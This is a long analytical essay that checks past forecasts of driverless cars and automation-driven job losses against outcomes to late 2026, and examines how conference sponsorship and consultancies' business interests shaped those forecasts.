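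In a September 2016 essay, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. The prediction about rides was not met. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021, and the self-driving cars its customers could order in Las Vegas in 2022 each carried two safety drivers.

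In January 2017, the chipmaker Nvidia and the carmaker Audi said at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, that they would have highly automated cars on the road by 2020, but they missed that date.

Tesla repeatedly missed its dates. In January 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that a Tesla would be able to drive itself from New York to Los Angeles by 2018, and he later scheduled a coast-to-coast demonstration for 2017. In 2017 he said that true autonomy was two years away. In April 2019 he promised "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, most of them cars that Tesla's customers already owned and could rent out through software. Brooks (2021) recorded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that there were none at the end of 2020. By then Musk had moved the date for full autonomy to 2021.

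| Company | Year of promise | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | Self-driving cars available before 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| BMW | 2016 | Cars at levels 3 to 5 in production in 2021 | Missed |
| Ford | 2016 | Level 4 vehicles in ride services in 2021 | Ended its self-driving programme in 2022 |
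| Lyft | 2016 | Most rides driverless by 2021 | Sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Nvidia and Audi | 2017 | Highly automated cars on the road by 2020 | Missed |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors | 2017 | Commercial launch at scale by 2019 | Driverless service from 2022; General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 |
| Tesla | 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; a small driverless service by 2026 |

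### The people who disagreed

Some of the most accurate statements of the time came from inside the industry. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the same CES in January 2017 that "none of us in the automobile or IT industries are close" to level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. Raquel Urtasun, who led Uber's self-driving laboratory, thought that self-driving cars on a small set of roads were fairly close but that nobody had a system reliable and safe enough to work everywhere, a distinction the headlines missed. In 2018 even John Krafcik, chief executive of Waymo, which has since carried the most passengers of any driverless-car company, said that a car able to drive in all conditions without human help would never exist.

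Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, responded to these forecasts with dated predictions of his own. His list, published on 1 January 2018, covered the next 32 years, and he promised to review it every New Year's Day. Most of the predictions about cars gave an earliest possible year. Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points, restricted by weather and time of day, would not open in a major American city before 2022. Ten major cities would not have such services before 2025, nor would half of the 100 biggest before 2028. A driverless taxi that could stop wherever the passenger liked would not operate before 2032, even within a limited area.

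In his January 2021 review, Brooks also checked 21 predictions about driverless cars that he had copied from a website in March 2017. Twelve had passed their dates without coming true, and he expected the three due in 2021 to fail too. He did not accept the pandemic as an excuse, arguing that forecasters are too optimistic because they leave no room for unexpected events such as Covid.

A prediction that something will happen no earlier than a given year can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, so a sceptic can avoid error by choosing distant years. Brooks did not choose very distant years, and some were close to the actual dates. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 11 cities in April, so it passed ten about a year after the earliest date he had allowed. His prediction also required the cars to be used with human drivers at other times, which Waymo's are not. His date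 of 2032 for a service that lets passengers choose where they start and finish looks too late, because Waymo's passengers can already do so within its service area. The car may still stop a short walk away.

Whether Brooks would agree depends on what counts as driverless. In 2021 he refused to count Waymo's service near Phoenix, which was open to the public and had no one at the wheel, because company staff still watched the cars remotely. He complained that journalists put "fully driverless" in the headline and mentioned the human helper only far down the story. He suggested they ask, for example, how many cars each remote worker looks after and whether a second car follows behind. His objection still partly applies. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 25 rides. But at that rate the cars do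 nearly all of the driving, and most passengers would call them driverless.

Litman reasoned from the history of cars. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to go from first sale to most new American cars, and airbags took 25 years and needed a federal mandate. Optimists had reasoned from digital cameras and smartphones, which are cheap, wear out quickly and rarely cause deaths when they fail. He singled out McKinsey and RethinkX for presenting conclusions with "unjustified certitude", even where the text said "could" or "might". The criticism is fair to RethinkX but harsh on McKinsey, whose report stated its conditions alongside the figure.

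### How wrong were the forecasts as a group?

Agrawal and colleagues made the most thorough check. They searched the research literature from 1990 to September 2022, traced citations back to their origins, and found 67 original timelines for the United States or the world in 43 sources. They added company promises from newspapers and press releases. They concluded that no timeline for mass deployment had been met, and that private companies had been more optimistic than public bodies and researchers.

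Their results make more sense when divided by the level of automation.

| Level forecast | Forecasts of commercial availability | Median years until available | Range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (driver must take over when alerted) | 3 | 5 | 4 to 9 |
| 4 (no driver, within limits) | 7 | 5 | 0 to 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 to 12 |
| 5 (no driver, anywhere) | 8 | 13 | 8 to 28 |

Where a source gave a range, these are the earlier dates. Researchers forecasting level 5 put it a median of 13 years away, and most of these sources date from after 2010, so many of those forecasts had not come due when the review closed. "None has been met" is therefore stronger evidence against the forecasts for levels 3 and 4, which were typically four or five years out, than against those for level 5.

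Most of the market-share forecasts have not reached their target dates either. Most of those that gave a share of all cars put automated vehicles at 10 to 25 per cent by 2030 and more than half by 2050. Ten per cent of the American fleet is about 25 million cars, roughly twice as many as McKinsey's progressive scenario would produce. Waymo has about 4,500. The common forecast in the academic literature was higher than McKinsey's, although Agrawal and colleagues describe it as modest.

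The company list contains 36 dated promises. Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of them, including six by Tesla, as missed by September 2022. They did not mark a promise by Renault-Nissan and Microsoft of self-driving city taxis for 2020, although its date had also passed. Eight more have come due since, and at least one, made by Chris Urmson in 2019, turned out about right. Urmson had led Google's project, and in 2014 he predicted that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019, so that his son would never need a licence. By 2019 he was running the developer Aurora and expected hundreds or perhaps thousands of self-driving cars within five years. Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025, which would take a fleet of about that size.

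One industry forecast was too pessimistic. According to the review, Zoox, an Amazon company, said in 2022 that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. Zoox began carrying members of the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, in a vehicle with no steering wheel.

The median company promise was four years ahead, against six for the published literature, but this is weaker evidence that companies were more optimistic than it looks, because the two samples differ in other ways. Agrawal and colleagues gathered the promises from the press, which prefers bold ones, and they acknowledge that their search was not systematic. The literature sample includes more forecasts of level 5, which raise its average. It also includes forecasts from RethinkX and several market research firms, so not all of its sources were disinterested researchers. Companies probably were more optimistic,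 and they had an obvious interest in sounding so, but the two-year gap between the medians is not a reliable measure of the difference.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's service has grown quickly from a small base. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, the company announced when it raised $16 billion in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). By the end of October it operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it also began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, which *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) compares to Tesla's entire service area in Houston.

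The best figures come from California, where operators must report to the state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, a record and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Hubbard points out that rides for the whole quarter fell 3 per cent from the previous one, to 4.08 million. Over the same months the cars drove 18 per cent more miles, and the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1 to 47.9 per cent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers or sent cars to prepare new areas. Reported collisions, which include even the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

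Waymo gives only a round number for the whole country. It announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March, and FutureSearch reports that a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million" on 17 November. If the national total is close to that, about 70 per cent of Waymo's business is in one state. FutureSearch thinks the total is probably between 550,000 and 700,000, since the fleet and its mileage have both grown.

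That leaves Waymo well short of its own target. At the start of the year it aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). The most successful company in the field still gives dates it is likely to miss, but it now runs a working service with about half the rides it aimed for, while its rivals of 2017 had no service.

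In November, California's vehicle regulator narrowed the conditions under which Waymo's level 4 cars may drive themselves. It barred them from freeways after they had driven into construction zones, and called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city it serves, and Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) quotes the company as calling the halt temporary. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months earlier in the year.

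Tesla is far behind Waymo. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that its taxis in Austin appeared to be running without supervisors by August. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles the following month, when Waymo's lead was about 200 million. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several large Chinese cities.

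These services fit the cautious wording of 2016, which described a driverless vehicle for hire in a defined area. Ford's date for one was 2021, and Waymo opened its first to the public in 2020, so the date was about right, though Ford did not meet it. The forecasts of scale were much less accurate. Assuming 1.5 people in each ride, Waymo provides roughly 250 million passenger miles a year. By RethinkX's own estimate, Americans travelled about 4 trillion in 2021, so Waymo's share is about one mile in 16,000. To reach 95 per cent by the end of 2030, driverless travel would have to double about 14 times in four years, or every three and a half months. Waymo's last reported doubling, from 250,000 rides a week to 500,000, took 11 months.

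Predictions about privately owned cars have fared worst. Google, BMW, Nissan, Volvo and Honda mostly promised cars that people could buy, but none of those promises led to a car that drives itself for a whole trip without anyone paying attention. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has carried paying passengers in Austin since 3 September, may be the first that people can buy. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, reports that every car built so far has gone to Tesla's own fleet and that the company plans to deliver a small number to customers before the end of the year.

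### What forecasters expect now

Newer forecasts give later dates and treat taxis separately from private cars. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that earlier forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s. It forecasts that assisted cars, in which a person still drives, will dominate new private vehicles through 2035 and beyond, and that large robotaxi fleets will remain limited to selected cities for the next decade. It forecasts that driverless long-distance trucks will be adopted sooner, because their commercial advantage is clearer.

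In his April 2026 revision, Litman expects level 5 cars to go on sale in some places in the late 2020s, at high prices and with limited abilities. He expects driverless cars to make up half of new sales around 2045 and half of all cars around 2060. His table shows slightly slower growth, with driverless cars making up 20 to 40 per cent of sales in the 2040s and 40 to 60 per cent in the 2050s. On his figures, 2 to 5 per cent of new cars will be driverless in the 2030s, compared with McKinsey's 15 per cent in 2030.

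Litman's method has worked well so far, but its precedents are all features that buyers chose or governments required in privately owned cars. A taxi operator can put thousands of driverless cars into a city without waiting for households to replace their own, which is how Waymo went from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities in nine months. Litman's dates are therefore a better guide to when people will own driverless cars than to when they will be able to hail them. He expects driverless taxis to become widely available in the 2030s, but they may well arrive sooner.

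## What was said about automation at technology events, and who paid for the stage?

Much of what the public heard about automation in those years came from a stage. At one trade show, for example, Nvidia and Audi promised highly automated cars for 2020. Technology companies often paid for the stands and lounges at these events, and sometimes for the sessions. Their payments are easier to document than any effect on what speakers said. Nobody seems to have counted the claims about automation at these events or compared sponsored sessions with the rest, so the evidence consists of price lists, programmes and a few well-recorded cases.

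### What sponsors bought

Event organisers sell tickets to visitors and sell companies access to those visitors. Web Summit, which began in Dublin in 2010 with 400 people and moved to Lisbon in 2016, advertised itself as Europe's largest technology marketplace. In its 2016 sales brochure, it promised sponsors 2,000 journalists and more than 50,000 attendees, including 7,000 chief executives. The brochure lists no price for a talk on a main stage, but all twelve confirmed speakers it advertised were company executives, from firms such as Cisco, Microsoft and Renault-Nissan.

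A large sponsor could also fill part of the programme. Mercedes-Benz (2017) announced that it was a main sponsor of that year's Web Summit and was organising more than 25 keynotes, workshops and discussions. Most of the main speakers it named were its own managers or ran its taxi and transport apps. It listed its main subjects as connected cars, shared services and electric driving, so it was not chiefly promoting driverless cars.

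IBM's *World of Watson 2016 Sponsorship Prospectus* (2016), a draft sales pack for its Las Vegas conference, lists six levels of sponsorship. The two most expensive gave sponsors breakout sessions, which are smaller talks held alongside the main programme. IBM recommended one of the $75,000 packages for "sharing thought leadership".

SXSW, a music, film and technology festival in Austin, Texas, had 2,128 conference sessions and 4,799 speakers in 2019. In its sales material for 2020, SXSW (2019) told advertisers that 26 per cent of attendees had at least $100,000 to spend at work. SXSW (2020) published a price for an official event listed in the schedule of the online edition that replaced the festival in 2021.

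| Event | What a company could buy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Web Summit, 2016 | Stand, smallest to largest | €17,500 to €625,000 |
| Web Summit, 2016 | Workshop for 30 people, per hour | €6,300 |
| Web Summit, 2016 | Sponsorship of the speakers' lounge | €250,000 |
| Web Summit, 2016 | Sponsorship of attendees' lanyards | €500,000 |
| IBM World of Watson, 2016 | Stand, one breakout session and one theatre presentation | $110,000 |
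| IBM World of Watson, 2016 | Larger stand, two breakout sessions and one theatre presentation | $190,000 |
| SXSW, 2020 | Trade-show stand, smallest to largest | $3,600 to $135,000 |
| SXSW, 2020 | Sponsorship of a conference track | Not published |
| SXSW Online, 2021 | Official event in the festival schedule | $5,500 |

SXSW labelled sponsored sessions "Presented by", and they seem to have been a small minority. The 2017 schedule for one hotel room lists 33 sessions from the Intelligent Future track (SXSW, 2017). Only one carries the label, a panel on transport presented by the insurer Allstate. Elsewhere in the same track, SXSW's *AI for Good* (2017) was an Intel session about the "autonomous things" that would arrive over the next decade. The session description, written by the participants, called Intel "foundational" to these things. In 2019 the aircraft maker Bell, which was developing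 an air taxi, presented three sessions in a row in one room. The first was "Death to Roadways: Ending Traffic with Flying Cars" (SXSW, 2019).

The sponsorship label identifies a company that paid for a session but not speakers whose employers sell the product under discussion, so a count of sponsored sessions understates how often sellers appeared on stage.

Some organisers sell keynotes outright, but prices from the period are hard to find. In 2025 the software company ConnectWise offered a 30-minute keynote at its own conference for $100,000 and breakout sessions for $15,000 each. That event was later and more specialised, so its prices are only a rough guide to what a slot cost in 2016.

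Organisers also pay speakers, and they hire well-known ones through speakers' bureaus, which negotiate the fee and keep a share. Bureaus usually quote fees on request, so the public seldom knows what a futurist earned for a particular talk.

### Gartner's one job in three

Events were a profitable business for Gartner. In the last quarter of 2014, it earned $122.2 million from 13 events with 23,453 attendees, or about $5,200 per attendee. It kept 56 per cent of this after direct costs, compared with 32 per cent for its consulting business. Both visitors and exhibitors pay. Gartner offers exhibitors "sponsored speaking sessions" on a current sales page, *Connect Face-to-Face with Leaders Shaping Tomorrow*, and promises them decision makers in "buy mode" on another page.

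Gartner's Symposium in Orlando was probably the largest event that quarter. On 6 October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, told the audience that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines by 2025". Computerworld presented the prediction as the kind of provocative claim Gartner typically made at the start of the conference. One listener, the technology chief of an environmental services company, thought the change resembled earlier periods of mechanization, when work had shifted slowly to new kinds of jobs.

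The company's press release about the speech, Gartner (2014), reports an audience of more than 8,500 and quotes Sondergaard as saying that "knowledge work will be automated", but it does not contain the one-in-three figure. The next day, at the same event, Gartner (2014) published ten predictions and wrote under one that smart machines "will not replace labor". Under another, it described refrigerators, robots and drones that would remove the need for grocery clerks and delivery drivers. Neither release gives a calculation for the one-in-three figure.

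The ten written predictions were better than the spoken one in that each had a date and a "near-term flag", an earlier development that clients could use to judge whether the prediction was on course. But their wording often made them impossible to test. For instance, Gartner predicted that by 2018 digital business would need 50 per cent fewer "business process workers" than "traditional models", but it defined neither term.

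Reporters repeated Sondergaard's spoken line within a day, with changes. Barajas (2014), in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*, quoted him accurately for the American broadcaster PBS, but the headline turned jobs that would be "converted" into jobs that robots would take over. Channel Daily News (2014) printed the date as 2015 instead of 2025. Four months later, Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015) gave Sondergaard's forecast as the disappearance of a third of existing knowledge workers' jobs by 2025. This version covers fewer people than "one in three jobs" but is worse for them, and it is unclear whether Sondergaard or the interviewer changed the claim.

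Gartner's forecasts stayed gloomy into 2017. That May, Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2022 machines might replace highly trained professionals in some tasks in medicine, law and IT. In December, Gartner (2017) forecast that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 but create 2.3 million, and that the net gain would reach two million in 2025. Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner analyst, said that most "calamitous warnings of job losses" confused AI with automation, but did not mention that Gartner had issued one of the best-known warnings. The December release does not explain how the figures were calculated and directs clients to a fuller report.

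The 2014 forecast covered all software and robots and the 2017 one covered only AI, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they are very hard to reconcile. A third of the world's roughly 3.2 billion jobs in 2014 was more than a billion, so the earlier forecast implied losing nearly 100 million jobs a year until 2025, about 50 times the loss Gartner later forecast for 2020. Even if Sondergaard meant only the United States, a third of jobs there was some 4.5 million a year, two and a half times the later worldwide figure.

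HfS Research, a smaller rival of Gartner, complained on its blog Horses for Sources in February 2016 that analysts could invent forecasts because few people would remember them two years later. In 2018 the blog's *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, by HfS founder Phil Fersht, compared Gartner's 2014 and 2017 forecasts. It also cited another Gartner prediction, that "robo-bosses" would supervise more than three million workers by 2018.

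Fersht's best argument was that Gartner had not explained where the new jobs would come from. Gartner's analysts described shops that would save on checkout staff and reinvest some of the savings in training sales assistants, which suggests shops would have fewer jobs. Fersht was attacking a competitor and had surveys to promote, and he admitted in the comments that everyone in his trade sometimes pontificated. His argument still holds, because anyone can check it against Gartner's release.

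| Gartner's forecast | When made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One in three jobs converted to software, robots and smart machines by 2025 | October 2014 | US employment rose 15 per cent between 2013 and 2024 |
| 1.8 million jobs lost to AI and 2.3 million created in 2020 | December 2017 | Nobody counts such jobs, and the pandemic hides any effect |
| Two million net new jobs from AI in 2025 | December 2017 | In November 2025 Gartner called the effect "neutral through 2026" |
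| More jobs created by AI than destroyed by 2028 | November 2025 | Not yet due |
| More than 500 million net new jobs by 2036 | October 2025 | Not yet due |

Headlines took "converted" to mean that machines would take over the jobs, and in that sense the first forecast failed. It may well have come true if the word meant only that software would change how people did the jobs, but that would not have been much of a warning.

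The 2017 forecast of a net gain of half a million jobs in 2020 was too small to test. The gain would have been less than 0.02 per cent of world employment, and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimated that the pandemic cut working hours that year by the equivalent of 255 million full-time jobs.

Gartner had expected job gains to overtake losses in 2020, but at its Barcelona symposium it gave the date as 2028 (Gartner, 2025). It repeated the 2028 forecast in May 2026 (Gartner, 2026) and did not mention the earlier date in either release. A month before the Barcelona symposium, Gartner had also forecast more than 500 million net new jobs by 2036, about 250 times the gain it had once expected for 2025.

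### Thomas Frey's two billion

Thomas Frey, a futurist who ran the DaVinci Institute, a small think tank in Colorado, first gave his best-known number at a TEDx event in Istanbul in February 2012, when he told the audience that more than two billion jobs would disappear by 2030. TEDx events are local conferences that use the TED name under licence. Frey's talk was about the future of universities, and he wrote on his blog afterwards that he had not had time to explain the figure on stage.

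In the blog post, Frey went through five areas, including electricity supply, driverless cars and 3D printing, and listed the jobs that would disappear and the jobs that would replace them. He did not add up any numbers to reach two billion. He called the prediction a wake-up call and expected plenty of new work to appear. The figure was therefore a rough guess at gross job losses.

In January 2018, MIT Technology Review published a list of forecasts that put Frey's prediction of two billion jobs lost by 2030 in the same column as McKinsey's 400 to 800 million and Gartner's 1.8 million. The list did not mention that McKinsey had analysed 800 occupations, while Frey had made his prediction in a talk. About 3.3 billion people had work that year, so Frey was predicting the loss of three jobs in five. The list also included his prediction that a billion jobs would disappear by 2022, which did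 not happen. For two billion to disappear by 2030, about 500 million would now have to go every year.

### Davos and the Fourth Industrial Revolution

The World Economic Forum chose "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as the theme of its Davos meeting in January 2016. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, had set out the idea in *Foreign Affairs* the month before and published a short book on it for the meeting. He argued that steam, electricity and computing had driven three earlier revolutions, and that a fourth was now combining digital, physical and biological technologies and moving faster than the others had.

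Davos raises money differently from a trade show. People attend by invitation, and the Forum gets its money mainly from annual fees paid by member and partner companies, many of which sell technology or advice about it. The theme suited these companies because it made separate products such as sensors, robots and gene sequencing look like parts of one change that every company had to prepare for.

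Critics disputed whether there was a fourth revolution. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who had published a book on the third, argued that Schwab was describing its continuation. In *Slate*, Elizabeth Garbee pointed out that authors had been announcing a fourth industrial revolution since 1940. No evidence could settle the dispute, because Schwab's theme included no number or date. *The Future of Jobs*, the Forum's survey of employers, projected a net loss of five million jobs. The Forum published it two days before the meeting opened, so reporters received the theme and the job figure in the same week. Readers could easily take the figure as a measure of the revolution.

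### Sophia

Sophia is a robot with a woman's face made of rubber, built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. It made one of its first public appearances at SXSW in March 2016, where David Hanson, the company's founder, asked it in front of a television camera whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it said it would. The exchange was a joke, and the clip was still circulating years later.

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had given the robot Sophia citizenship. The following month Sophia appeared at Web Summit, where organisers expected more than 60,000 people (Faget, 2017, *Web Summit hits Lisbon*). By then Hanson had told an American talk-show audience that the robot was "basically alive".

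Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist, gave journalists a much more modest account that November. He said Sophia could recite a speech that staff had written, or work as a chatbot that looked at people's faces, listened for familiar phrases and chose a reply from a prepared stock. The company also used the robot as a test bed for its AI research. Goertzel conceded that it was not ideal for people to believe Sophia had human intelligence, but he thought a smiling face made the prospect of such intelligence feel real to audiences in a way that technical explanation could not.

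Joanna Bryson, who studied AI ethics at the University of Bath, dismissed the robot's citizenship as nonsense and worried about what it implied for people's rights. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, said the robot was to AI as conjuring is to real magic. Goertzel's own description of the performances supports that comparison. An audience watching a scripted conversation could not tell which of the robot's modes was running, and so learned almost nothing about whether machines could do a job or hold a conversation.

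### A talk compared with a report

The consultancies' reports were often misread, but sceptics could check their calculations. Coelli and Borland were able to rerun Frey and Osborne's calculation because the scores were public, and anyone can change PwC's two-thirds allowance for barriers and see how the net result changes. Sondergaard's sentence included no calculation to rerun, no range and no definition of a converted job, and four months after the speech Gartner's head of research was apparently giving a different version. When MIT Technology Review misrepresented the Oxford study, Frey and Osborne asked for a correction and got it, but a clip or a remembered line from a conference has no equivalent page to correct.

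The contrast is weaker for reports that only paying clients can read. Gartner's forecast of December 2017 was based on a report, but the public saw only the press release. INFORMS, an American society for analytics specialists, reprinted most of that release almost word for word in its magazine. *Consultancy reports on AI, tech spend & digital fragmentation* (2018) gave the forecast of two million net new jobs but no method, though the magazine's readers were as well equipped as anyone to ask about it. Leslie Willcocks, a London School of Economics professor who had spent three years reviewing the evidence on automation, commented under Fersht's post on Horses for Sources that neither of Gartner's predictions came close to being well informed, and that "as an academic it is always very difficult to outgun the marketing".

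These four cases are famous because they were extreme, so they are a poor guide to ordinary conference talks. They show that a claim made on stage could spread widely with no published reasoning behind it, but not that sponsors asked for such claims. Gartner's head of research made the boldest prediction at Gartner's own event, and Frey made his at a conference whose rules forbid paying speakers.

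### Sceptics and researchers on the same stages

Organisers also invited critics to speak, sometimes in the same room. *One Answer to Driverless Cars* (2017) was the last session listed in the SXSW room with 33 sessions, two days after Allstate's panel. Its speakers included Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Missy Cummings of Duke University. They discussed cars that would leave a person in control and step in only to prevent a crash. According to the programme, occasional crashes had made clear that "drivers must remain vigilant". Carnegie Mellon University reported that the dean of its computer science school gave a talk on AI at the same festival.

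Some sessions covered the wider dangers of AI. *Untold AI* (2019), announced by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was an SXSW panel on whether science fiction gives people the wrong idea of AI's risks. It brought together novelists, a designer from IBM and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. For the 2020 festival, SXSW scheduled *Do Self-Driving Cars Need Emotional Intelligence?*, a session on why driverless vehicles would arrive gradually and share the road with human drivers for decades. That forecast was better than most carmakers' forecasts. The city of Austin cancelled the festival because of the pandemic a week before it was due to open.

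Few academic conferences could have offered these speakers an audience drawn from more than 70,000 people, most of whom did not work in computing. It is unknown how many attendees chose to hear the sceptics, or how often reporters did. Analyst firms were sometimes sceptical themselves. Five months before its forecast of net job gains, Gartner (2017) warned that software companies were confusing customers by attaching the term AI to their products, a practice it called "AI washing". In the same release, it reported that "artificial intelligence" had risen from outside the top 100 search terms on its website to seventh place in sixteen months.

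## What did the forecasters stand to gain?

Very few forecasters sold their forecasts to the public. Consulting firms gave reports away to win clients, analyst firms relied on a reputation for foresight, and companies building driverless cars needed investors. Think tanks, universities and newspapers gained attention. The evidence that money influenced which numbers people repeated is stronger than the evidence that it made the numbers large.

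### What a free report earns

Consultancies charge for nearly everything except their research reports. McKinsey set up its Global Institute in 1990, and other firms soon followed. Matthias Kipping of York University in Canada writes in Global Dialogue's *Consulting Think Tanks* (2018) that managers have to justify paying for outside advice, and published research helps them argue that a firm knows more than they do. Reports also introduce the firm to industries and countries where it has few clients. Kipping cites a less flattering academic explanation, that management ideas make managers afraid of the future. On this account, the reports describe a threat but give only generic answers, which leads the reader to call the firm.

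In 2015 the Association of Management Consulting Firms, a trade body, surveyed 692 executives who bought consulting or influenced its purchase, and 108 people at consulting and IT services firms. *Thought Leadership* reported that 63 per cent of the executives had passed a good publication on to colleagues, 31 per cent had gone to a talk on its subject, and 26 per cent had invited the firm that published it to present. One in five had tried to follow the advice without hiring anyone. The firms spent an average of 0.9 per cent of revenue on writing and promoting such material, and estimated that it brought in 37 enquiries a month.

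Press coverage also matters to these firms. Sixty per cent of the executives said they relied on the *Wall Street Journal*'s website for consultants' ideas, while only 24 per cent relied on the consultancies' own sites. A figure that journalists quote can therefore bring in business even if few clients open the report.

Most of the evidence on whether free reports win consulting work comes from people with a stake in the answer. Czerniawska and Ainsworth, in *Thought leadership* (2014), reported that 16 per cent of senior executives had bought consulting after reading a firm's publications, and called McKinsey the "past master" of creating a market by drawing attention to a new issue. Both worked for Source, a company that advises consultancies on their publications. In a later article urging firms to improve their publications, Source Global Research admitted to "an elephant-sized interest".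 Its survey of 3,872 buyers, *Client Perceptions of Thought Leadership* (2024), found that 69 per cent could not recall any publication that had stood out in the past year. Free reports probably do win work, but nobody independent seems to have measured how much.

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington make a harsher case in their book *The Big Con*. RealClearBooks' *Consulting Ourselves to Death* (2023) quotes their view that consultancies depend less on scarce knowledge than on the means "to create an impression of value". In Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, they describe the industry as surfing each new wave of dysfunction in capitalism. On climate change, they found firms' websites full of well-designed free reports on sustainability for every industry, according to Radanović's review, also titled *The Big Con* (2024). Automation was a similarly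 attractive subject because it was uncertain, long-term and relevant to every client, but this is only an analogy.

### From a forecast to a sales talk

By 2016 the large consultancies were selling robotic process automation (RPA), software that does clerical work by operating other programs as a person would, for example by copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte, KPMG, Accenture fight to help clients use robotic process automation* (2016) called the competition a "pitched battle". Deloitte published a report on the subject every year, and the titles went from *The robots are coming* in 2015 to *The robots are here* in 2016 and *The robots are ready. Are you?* in 2017.

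A talk from December 2016 shows how a forecast could help sell this software. In *The impact of RPA and AI in accounting and finance* (Tanaka, 2016), Junichi Tanaka, a partner at KPMG's consulting arm in Japan, told a forum of finance directors that 47 per cent of jobs were highly likely to be automated in the next 10 to 20 years. His slide credited Oxford but did not mention that the figure was for American jobs. It also credited McKinsey with a forecast that RPA would replace more than 100 million knowledge workers, or a third of all jobs, by 2025. In a footnote, Tanaka explained that the original term was "smart robot", which he treated as the same thing as RPA. The figure of a third of all jobs looks like Gartner's forecast for the same year, but he did not credit Gartner.

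Tanaka then described an insurer that had cut an office from 200 people to 20, said that KPMG could help install any of the available products, and advised starting early with small pilots. Using figures from Japan's economy ministry, he also said that preparing for automation would leave 5.7 million more jobs than doing nothing.

Tanaka was using Frey and Osborne's forecast about machine learning to sell a different technology. In his own slides, he classed the RPA then in practical use as automation of routine tasks, and noted that no products yet existed for the most advanced kind.

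KPMG's British firm was more careful with the same McKinsey figure. Its sales brochure *Accelerating Automation* (2017) describes the 100 million workers as "impacted" by automation instead of replaced. It advertises more than 50 completed projects, some of which cut staff by 25 or 45 per cent, but warns that savings are often harder to achieve than clients expect.

Source Global Research's *The Impact of Cognitive Technologies on Our Working Lives* (June 2016) reviewed what consulting firms had published on the subject since the start of 2015. Few firms had done their own research on how automation would affect workers, and those that cited other research mostly used the Oxford and Gartner figures. Source recommended one Deloitte guide to RPA but found other firms' reports less informative and "more obviously intended to promote services". The review came out before PwC's estimates and McKinsey's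 main ones, so its complaint about missing research applies only to the early part of the period.

RPA was still a small business. Jones (2017), in *Automation and Professional Services*, put worldwide spending on RPA software and services at $271 million in 2016. American companies alone spent $58.7 billion on consulting that year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Consulting spending rises, Big Four benefit* (2017). The firms were competing for a market they expected to grow. Tanaka showed his audience a forecast of nearly $5 billion for 2020, while Jones expected $1.2 billion by 2021, though the two may have defined the market differently.

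### Firms that sell predictions

Well before these reports appeared, sociologists of expectations were studying how claims about the future move money, attention and policy in the present. Pollock and Williams (2010) give the usual example in *The business of expectations*. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate. Chipmakers believed him and paid for the research needed to keep up, which helped make the prediction come true.

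Expectations can also attract money. Pollock and Williams cite Geels and Smit, who argued that early promises are high because innovators need sponsors, not because forecasters are ignorant. Carrigan, in *The consequences of our expectations*, summarises the sociologist Jens Beckert's argument that shared expectations also help people coordinate. Vicsek (2021) applied these ideas to the debate about jobs in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, arguing that the main expert positions treated technology as if it acted by itself and hid how uncertain the future was, which made it harder to discuss other futures for work. Vicsek was interpreting the debate and did not measure its effects.

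Pollock and Williams stress that belief in a forecast does not guarantee that it will come true. Investors and carmakers spent billions of dollars based on the forecast dates for driverless cars, but the cars were still late.

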